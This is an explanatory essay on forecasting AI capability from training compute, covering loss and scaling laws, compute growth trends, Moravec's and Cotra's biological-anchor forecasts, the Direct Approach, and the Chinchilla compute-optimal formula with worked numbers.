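# Can AI capability be predicted from computing power, and can experiment run ahead of theory?

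## What is being predicted, and what would count as understanding

Most of today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions that developers train by adjusting them over an enormous number of examples until they do a task well. Since about 2012, developers have used exponentially more computing power for training, and the systems have become more capable as that power has grown. The relation is regular enough that researchers fit curves to it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argued that such curves make it less risky to invest in a larger model, even though nobody can say precisely how well the model will do any particular task. The curves come from measurement, and nobody has derived them from first principles. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), engineers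 still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error, and theory plays little role in their daily work.

This raises two questions. How well can anyone predict what a system will be able to do from the amount of computing power planned for it? And can developers keep making more capable systems by experiment, without knowing why training works or what the trained systems do internally? The questions are related because people can extrapolate a regular trend without knowing its cause. For a while that may be all an engineer needs, but it gives the engineer no way to tell when the trend will break.

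Older sciences have been in this position. Robert Boyle reported in 1662 that halving the volume of a trapped gas doubles its pressure. The rule works well for ordinary air and badly for strongly compressed gas. Physicists took about two centuries to explain the failure (molecules take up room and attract one another), which let them calculate where it would begin. Simon and colleagues compare the regularities of neural networks to Boyle's and Kepler's laws, which people discovered before they could explain them. They write that they "still do not know" why a network's error falls along the particular curve it does.

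One such trend did break in 2026. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the prediction error of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

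The cause of the bend is in dispute. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is a mundane one, that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used spare computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays but doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend is an artefact of measurement. If gw is right, even a perfect theory of neural networks would not have forecast the bend, because it came from one company's schedule. A theory could at most have predicted how far the error would drop once the company got its larger training runs working.

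### Networks, training and loss

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, which may represent text or an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by stored values, adds up the results, and then applies a simple step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The stored values are the network's parameters, or weights. A large language model has many billions of them, and nobody sets them by hand.

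Training sets the model's parameters. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the first stage, pretraining. The developer starts with random parameters and takes a passage from a very large body of text. At each point in the passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program compares these probabilities with what actually came next and uses calculus to nudge each parameter in the direction that makes the real text slightly more probable. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The developer hopes that the regularities the parameters absorb will also help with text the model has never seen.

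Post-training turns the resulting predictor into a useful system. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Raschka (2026) divides the work slightly differently in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, saying that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training makes it accessible to the model, and the harness, the software that gives the model tools and files, lets the model apply it.

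Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pretraining takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, an approximation that *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*.

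Loss is the average error in predicting unseen text, and lower is better. Suppose a model has read "The train arrived" and the text goes on "two hours late". The model assigned these probabilities to the words that actually came:

| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| two | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| hours | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| late | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The loss on these three words is the average of the right-hand column, about 0.77. A model that had given each word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given "two" a probability of only 0.01, the average would have been 1.84. No model can reach zero on real text, because the same words can be followed by different ones. A train can also arrive early or empty, for example.

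Greene points out that if the logarithms are taken to base 2, the same sum gives the number of bits an ideal compression program would need to store the passage with the model's help, here about 3.3. This is why Pachocki can describe pretraining as building either a predictor or a compressor. Researchers also quote perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.77 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.15, as if the model were choosing among slightly more than two equally likely words. OpenAI's term "log-perplexity" is therefore another name for loss.

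OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary by overfeed.news, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%, which gives little reason to expect new mathematics.

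A loss figure also depends on the text being predicted and how it is split into tokens. Code is easier to predict than poetry, and a model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Mowshowitz lists this among the main weaknesses of loss as a common measure. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

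Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what a model can do. They commonly treat the score as a measurement of capability, but how well it measures capability depends partly on how closely the test resembles the training text. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) discusses this resemblance.

### The chain from hardware to practical use

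Predicting the consequences of computing hardware depends on four links: hardware provides compute, compute lowers loss, lower loss improves performance on tasks, and better performance makes a system useful in practice. Any of these links can hold while an adjacent one fails.

Compute is easy to calculate from hardware. Thirty thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that rate for 100 days, perform about 10²⁶ operations. But chips break down, sit idle waiting for data, or are used to answer customers' questions instead of for training. A company may also own the hardware and fail to make a larger training run work. gw says this happened at OpenAI for two years before 2026.

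A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of compute, model size or amount of data. Simon and colleagues describe it as holding within an architectural family, meaning networks of the same general design. Better methods or data shift the whole curve, so the same compute gives a lower loss. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and a bend in it could come from more compute, better methods or both. Raschka says he would still love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the two.

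Predicting task performance from loss is harder. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137, according to figures oaoage gives from Anthropic. Ranking these models by loss would therefore put GPT-4.5 above o3, even though o3 scored higher.

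Even without reinforcement learning, the link between loss and task performance is uneven. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. The later work by Lourie and colleagues relies on a more encouraging result from other researchers, that models with equal loss have equal abilities if the pretraining data stay the same, even when their size or design differs. Both findings can be true, because it may still be impossible to predict the abilities at a lower loss until someone trains a model to that loss and tests it.

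Practical use depends on things no benchmark covers, including cost, reliability and how well the harness fits the job. A high average score is of little use to an employer if the system fails at the task they need done. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 described systems that excelled at complex work but failed at simple tasks such as counting objects.

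### Two things called theory

When people say that nobody understands these systems, they may have either of two gaps in mind.

One missing piece is a theory that explains why training works at all and predicts how well it will work for a given network, body of data and amount of compute. Simon and colleagues call such a theory "learning mechanics" and compare it to physics. It would describe aggregates such as the loss, much as the physics of gases describes pressure without tracking each molecule. They say it should start from a first-principles description of training, make numerical predictions that experiments can check, and specify where it stops applying. A fitted scaling law meets only the second requirement. It is not derived from first principles, and its formula does not indicate the scale at which it will stop holding. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the slope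 of the scaling curve, but no framework yet predicts that slope reliably from the data and the design of the network.

The other gap concerns what a particular trained model does internally when it produces an answer. Researchers in interpretability, a field Simon and colleagues liken to biology, look for the mechanisms behind such a model's behaviour. They have found some, though the work remains largely qualitative.

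Predicting a model's loss is a different problem from understanding how it produces its answers, and solving one would not solve the other. Someone with a complete theory of training might be able to calculate the loss of a model ten times larger than any in existence, but not tell whether it answers a medical question from knowledge of the disease or from a cue in the wording. Tracing that mechanism in a current model would not be enough to predict the loss of a future one either. Simon and colleagues still expect the two lines of research to help each other. A theory of training could test assumptions that interpretability researchers now take for granted, for instance that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal values.

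In both cases, a developer can record every parameter at every step of training and knows exactly which equation updates it. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity, because billions of quantities all affect one another and nobody has managed to describe the data in simple terms.

### An average, an ability or a date

"AI progress is predictable" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the rest.

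Averages, such as the next model's loss or its overall score across many tests, are the easiest things to forecast because they smooth out the oddities of single tasks. But the trend still depends on what is averaged. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI compared four metrics of general capability. Progress sped up on three of them around the time reasoning models arrived, while the fourth, an index from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. That benchmark allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

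A particular ability is harder to forecast than general performance. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* made this its central contrast in 2022, arguing that general performance improves smoothly with scale, while specific abilities can appear abruptly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, made a similar complaint about the published loss figures, remarking that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI's own forecast is open to the same objection, because it gives a level of loss without naming the abilities. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, overfeed.news reports.

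Predicting a date requires everything the other forecasts require, plus the speed at which compute and better methods will arrive, which depends on budgets, factories and luck in research. A forecaster could therefore be right about what happens at a given loss and still get the year wrong. The fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of OpenAI's window, would take a little over three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but between five and six months at the pace since February 2026.

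METR's time horizon has the same sensitivity. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, but for more recent models the estimate dropped to about 3.5 months (*METR Time Horizons*). Going from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks takes six doublings, so the change shortens the expected wait from 42 months to about 21. The expected date moves even more if the forecaster lets the rate itself increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), Cotra wrote that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

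## How computing power has grown, and forecasts that read ability off it

Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. It puts the total rise since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold. For notable AI systems of every kind, Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Developers rarely publish such figures, so larger runs have probably taken place since.

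Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, measured in doublings. The cost of a leading training run rises about 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates would increase compute 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured growth. Chip performance per dollar improves in spurts. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips.

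Some of the extra money pays for running the same chips longer. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. If training compute grows fivefold a year, more chips or faster ones must account for the remaining growth of about 3.6-fold. Using more chips has contributed the most since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

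### What could slow the growth

Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who starts one longer than a year commits to chips and methods that age during the run. On the current trend, runs would last a full year by about 2029 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 2026 to 2036). If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, the computing power used in the largest runs would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. After five years, the largest run would use about a fifth as much computing power as the old trend implied.

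Electric power limits the size of a single site. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 100-day training run using the whole site at 40% of peak speed would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as Grok 4's training. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 reaches that level around the end of 2026, so the trend is still physically possible. Sustaining it gets harder after that. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A training run that kept up with the trend would by then need nearly 3 × 10²⁸ operations, which would occupy all of Hyperion for about seven months.

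Chip production is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading companies can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI reports that they can still do this because others hold a lot of the AI compute. Within a few years, though, the leading companies may hold so much of it that their growth depends on total production. Investment in AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, and speeding up production would take much more. Training costs are also a constraint, since at 3.5-fold growth a year, a $1 billion run would become a $150 billion run after four years.

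Training text may also run short. Pretraining compute grows with both parameters and tokens, so a developer who raises the two equally needs about 2.2 times as much text each year to use five times as much compute. At that rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would have to exceed 500 trillion after five years. Developers can repeat text, generate more with models, or move compute into reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own attempts. Epoch AI still expects the growth in compute, power and cost to continue through 2030.

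### Moravec and Kurzweil: the brain as a quantity of computing

Forecasters can use this regular growth to predict ability by estimating how much computing power intelligence needs and finding the year when the curve reaches that level. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the reasoning in *Power and Presence* (1998), where he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". On this view, hardware determines which programs anyone can usefully implement, and the programs follow once the hardware is cheap.

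Many of Moravec's colleagues disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. McCarthy joked that the field lacked two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec drew his evidence from computer vision, his own field. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he reports that 1 MIPS (a million instructions a second) was enough for a computer to track a white line, but following a road took 100 MIPS and a coarse sense of three-dimensional space took 1,000. He argues that AI started slowly because its programs stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, while general computing power grew 100,000-fold. Researchers had moved to cheaper machines as their budgets tightened and their numbers grew. Chess was an exception because companies lent its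 programmers supercomputers and special chips. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

His estimate for the brain starts with the retina, whose function researchers understand fairly well. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, or 10 million detections a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 10⁹ instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he multiplies by that ratio to get 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

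Moravec estimated the date by asking when a machine of that power would cost about $1,000, since nobody would use a supercomputer to do one person's job. AI programs in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, so they needed 200,000 times as much power, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers were then doubling in power every 12 months, which would have closed the gap around 2016. At the 18-month pace of the 1980s, it would have closed around 2024. Moravec settled on the 2020s.

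Scaling up from the retina to the brain is the weak step. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and his answer rose tenfold to 10¹⁴. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second per connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶, or 200 times Moravec's later figure. In 2001 Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level in 2023, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imagined dialogue with several generations of forecasters. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil at a talk why chips would keep improving at the same pace once machines as clever as people, and much faster, were designing them. Kurzweil answered that the machines' help was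 what would keep the trend on course.

Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. Graphics cards that sold for under $1,000 in the mid-2020s perform around 10¹⁴ operations a second at the low precision neural networks use. They fall short of the machine Kurzweil forecast by a factor of about 200, a gap that would take another 13 years to close at 49% growth a year.

No cheap computer could run a human-level mind by either man's hardware date. The most capable systems of 2026 run in data centres, and both men estimated only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. A computer doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 160,000 years to train Grok 4. Moravec did expect factories to train robots on supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own computer, but even that would take about 160 years. He also allowed time for programs to catch up with the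 hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, so that forecast is not yet due.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, wrote a long draft report centred on AI training. It forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", software with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she gave a working definition of that impact as the world economy growing ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

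The report asks when a developer could afford enough compute to train such a system. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of "training" is enough and set out six hypotheses about the amount, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI gives her median and weight for each in a guide to the report:

| Anchor | What stands in for training | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
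|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback within weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
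| Evolution | all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

The three horizon anchors, to which Cotra gives most of the weight, multiply three quantities. The first is the number of operations a brain-sized model performs per second of material. The second is the effective horizon, which is the number of seconds of material needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The third is the number of such trials, which Cotra took from the scaling laws of existing networks. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while learning to run a research project might take months of material for each trial. Cotra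 called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and her range for it runs from one second to a billion seconds.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how Cotra converted a compute requirement into a date. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price per FLOP would halve every 2.5 years. She assumed that the largest training budget would be $1 billion in 2025 and would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years; the table uses 2.5 years.

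| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP affordable | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 4.7 × 10³² |
| 2045 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 2.9 × 10³¹ |

The affordable amount overtakes the needed amount in 2044, by which time the budget has reached its maximum. Cotra also capped the total gain from better algorithms, at a level that varied between anchors. A 100-fold cap would move the date in this example to 2051, close to the year by which her full model, combining all the anchors, gave a 50% chance of transformative AI. *Biological Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), summarises the full model's forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

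In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her forecast earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by around 2040 and 60% by 2050. She now thought that automating AI research would be enough to trigger the rest of the transformation, and that models could learn to do this research from short-horizon training. Her earlier estimate of the 2020 price of compute had also been almost ten times too high.

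Her inputs implied that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. That is remarkably close for a forecast made when the largest run was more than a thousand times smaller. The growth she forecast after 2025 looks much too slow. She assumed that budgets would double every two years, which is 1.4-fold growth a year, but costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year.

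Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, the part she said she had spent the least time on. She assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, but later estimates put the rate at about 200%. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calculates that it grew 10.7-fold a year, while her model and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson had predicted 3.6-fold. (The inputs in the table, which describe the years after 2025, imply only about 2.5-fold.) John Crox, whose 2025 review supplied Alexander's figures, put the measured rates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. The date in the worked example above also falls, from 2044 to 2030, if algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 and compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025, with no change to the anchor.

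The lifetime anchor has already been roughly tested. If training efficiency has tripled each year since 2020, Grok 4's training was worth about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, ten times that anchor's median. The world economy was not doubling every two and a half years in late 2026, so the anchor was probably too low. Cotra seems to have suspected this, since she gave it a weight of only 5%. The short-horizon anchor is still about a thousand times higher than Grok 4's figure.

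### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a method based on training loss rather than on comparisons with the brain. They asked how low the loss must fall before nobody could tell a model's writing from a person's. Liu (2024) works through the argument in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*.

A judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a human or a model wrote it. At each token the judge compares how probable it was under each hypothesis and updates the odds, stopping when they reach ten to one. For an ideal judge, each token moves the logarithm of the odds by an average amount equal to the model's reducible loss, the part above the minimum that even a perfect model would have. The number of tokens before the judge decides is therefore

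tokens survived ≈ *s* × ln 10 ÷ reducible loss

where *s* is a slowdown factor for real judges, who extract less from each token than an ideal one would. Halving the reducible loss doubles how long the model survives.

Liu then calculated the compute needed from a scaling law published by DeepMind researchers in 2022, under which the reducible loss is 1070 ÷ *C*^0.154 for a training run of *C* FLOP. For GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives a reducible loss of 0.14. With a slowdown factor of 10, its survival length would be about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A 4,000-word scientific paper is 27 times as long. Since 100 times the compute only doubles the survival length, a model that could write a convincing paper would need about two billion times GPT-4's compute, or 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Liu estimated that this would cost 200 years of world output and concluded that the first artificial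 general intelligence would not be a scaled-up GPT.

That figure is almost the same as Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, but the agreement is largely luck, because the slowdown factor is close to a guess. Liu estimated it at between 5 and 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had talked to a human or a bot. An internal poll of Epoch AI's staff gave a median of 53. The exponent in the scaling law is small, so raising the slowdown factor from 10 to 53 divides the compute needed by about 50,000.

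Barnett and Besiroglu let users of their interactive model choose how fast algorithms improve, investment grows and prices fall, and those choices affect the forecast date even more. Liu held prices and methods fixed, assumed that half of world output went to the project, and got a date of 2133. If effective compute instead grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-4's release in 2023, the same requirement is met in 2032.

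Barnett and Besiroglu offered the method as an upper bound on the compute needed. A model that can pass for a scientist over a whole paper could presumably do a scientist's work, but another model might do that work without being able to pass for one. Consistent with this, no known training run by late 2026 had come within a factor of a million of 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, yet OpenAI's models were already producing new mathematics. Liu's conclusion also holds up in the sense that developers had by then added a great deal of reinforcement learning to plain text prediction.

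### Disputes over the method

Cotra's anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, and even Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of a single brain's speed differ by a factor of 200. The usual defence of forecasts based on such uncertain numbers is that, when computing power grows exponentially, a large error in the requirement has only a small effect on the date. At the growth rate in the table above, a tenfold error moves the date by about two and a half years, and at 10.7-fold a year, by less than one year. Alexander adds that removing every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's result, because the extremes cancel out.

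*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, disputes that the errors cancel. Averaging several estimates reduces error only if a sound process produced each of them, and the essay takes the nematodes, which supply over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, as a sign that the process here was unsound. The defence from exponential growth seems good for errors of a factor of ten or a hundred, but it does not work for a range of 13 orders of magnitude, which still amounts to more than a decade at the faster growth rate and over 30 years at the slower.

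Yudkowsky's objection would hold even if neuroscientists agreed exactly on how much computation the brain performs. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy quite differently from brains, and they use computation differently too. In his account, the date of human-level AI depends on the available hardware, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a given state of knowledge requires; forecasters have a good graph only of the hardware.

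Yudkowsky predicted from this that estimates based on today's methods would tend to overstate the compute needed and give too late a date, because knowledge accumulates. He also objected to treating better methods as a steady reduction in the compute needed. If that requirement halves every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players a decade later, with only 8 to 16 times its computing power. He thought this was plainly false, because in 2006 nobody knew how to train deep networks well, however much compute they had.

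Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report on narrower grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the criticisms he had heard and valued the method for the limits it puts on when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI similarly calls training one huge model with known methods an unusually brute-force route, so the year such training becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives by any route. This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but it means giving up the median of 2050, the number people remembered.

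Alexander thinks the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. He argues that progress has stayed smooth and measurable in effective compute, and that a single wrong growth rate explains most of the error. The LessWrong essay disagrees, arguing that inference compute was just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier generations of GPT each took about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 took only two or three times as much as GPT-4, and much of its improvement came from longer reasoning when the model is used. A commenter replies that this was a one-off gain worth about two years, since long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

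Both are partly right. Yudkowsky predicted the direction of the error, and his argument explains it, since the faster growth was largely growth in knowledge. But he offered no growth rate, and in 2021 correcting Cotra's would have given a more useful forecast than discarding her model.

David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, found a problem that this repair does not fix. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other technology with its natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same estimate in 2000 or 2040. If so, her model's starting point for algorithmic progress has little to do with the algorithms of 2020. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

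A weaker form of Moravec's claim that hardware determines what anyone can implement still holds. According to Epoch AI's guide, many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and worked well only once researchers had far more compute. By Moravec's figures, training Grok 4 on the best supercomputers of 1998 would have taken about five million years, so no amount of insight into that method would have produced it then. But the limit depends on the method. GPT-4.5 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, while GPT-5, released a few months later and more capable, took about half that.

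## How training loss falls as compute grows

Liu's estimate of the compute needed to write a convincing scientific paper used a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Developers use such laws to choose a leading model's size and amount of training text in advance, because they can usually afford to train it only once. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the final losses and extend the curve to the planned run. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, the small models normally share the large one's architecture and mix of training text, and differ only in the number of parameters and the amount of text.

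### The formula

For the DeepMind law, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted the final losses with the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The term *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from too little text. *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. The best fit had *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. More compute can lower only the last two terms, which together make up the reducible loss.

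The division into three terms follows a standard argument in statistics, but the exponents come from measurement. Power laws like these fit much better than exponential curves. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that the power laws' mean squared error was at least five times smaller in nearly every case, even for models trained to predict random walks instead of language.

### Dividing compute between parameters and text

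A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Since training compute *C* is roughly 6*ND*, choosing *N* also fixes *D* at *C*/(6*N*). Putting that into the formula leaves the loss as a function of *N* alone:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*(6*N*/*C*)^β

As *N* grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when

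α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

Solving for the best number of parameters and tokens gives

*N* = *G*(*C*/6)^(β/(α+β)) and *D* = (1/*G*)(*C*/6)^(α/(α+β)), where *G* = (α*A*/β*B*)^(1/(α+β))

With the fitted constants, the exponents are 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for tokens. A developer with ten times as much compute should therefore use about 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues also found the best split between parameters and text without the formula. They trained models of various sizes at each of nine compute budgets and plotted loss against size. The lowest point of each U-shaped curve marked the best size for that budget. This method gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for text, and another method, based on complete training curves, gave 0.50 for both. The practical rule was to increase parameters and text in equal proportion, at about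 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. With roughly the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. In the formula, Gopher's parameter term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, while Chinchilla's are 0.08 and 0.16. The predicted loss falls from 1.99 for Gopher to 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a public collection of texts, although they warn that its larger training set may have included more of the test material. They had only these two comparable runs at that scale.

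### What ten times more compute buys

If the developer always uses the best split, the reducible loss is proportional to *C*^(−αβ/(α+β)), a result that Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, state in general form. The constants above give the exponent of −0.154 that Liu used. Ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, which is a fall of 30%. The formula gives these values:

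| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.449 | 2.139 | |
| 10²³ | 0.315 | 2.005 | 0.134 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.221 | 1.911 | 0.094 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 1.845 | 0.066 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.109 | 1.799 | 0.046 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.077 | 1.767 | 0.032 |

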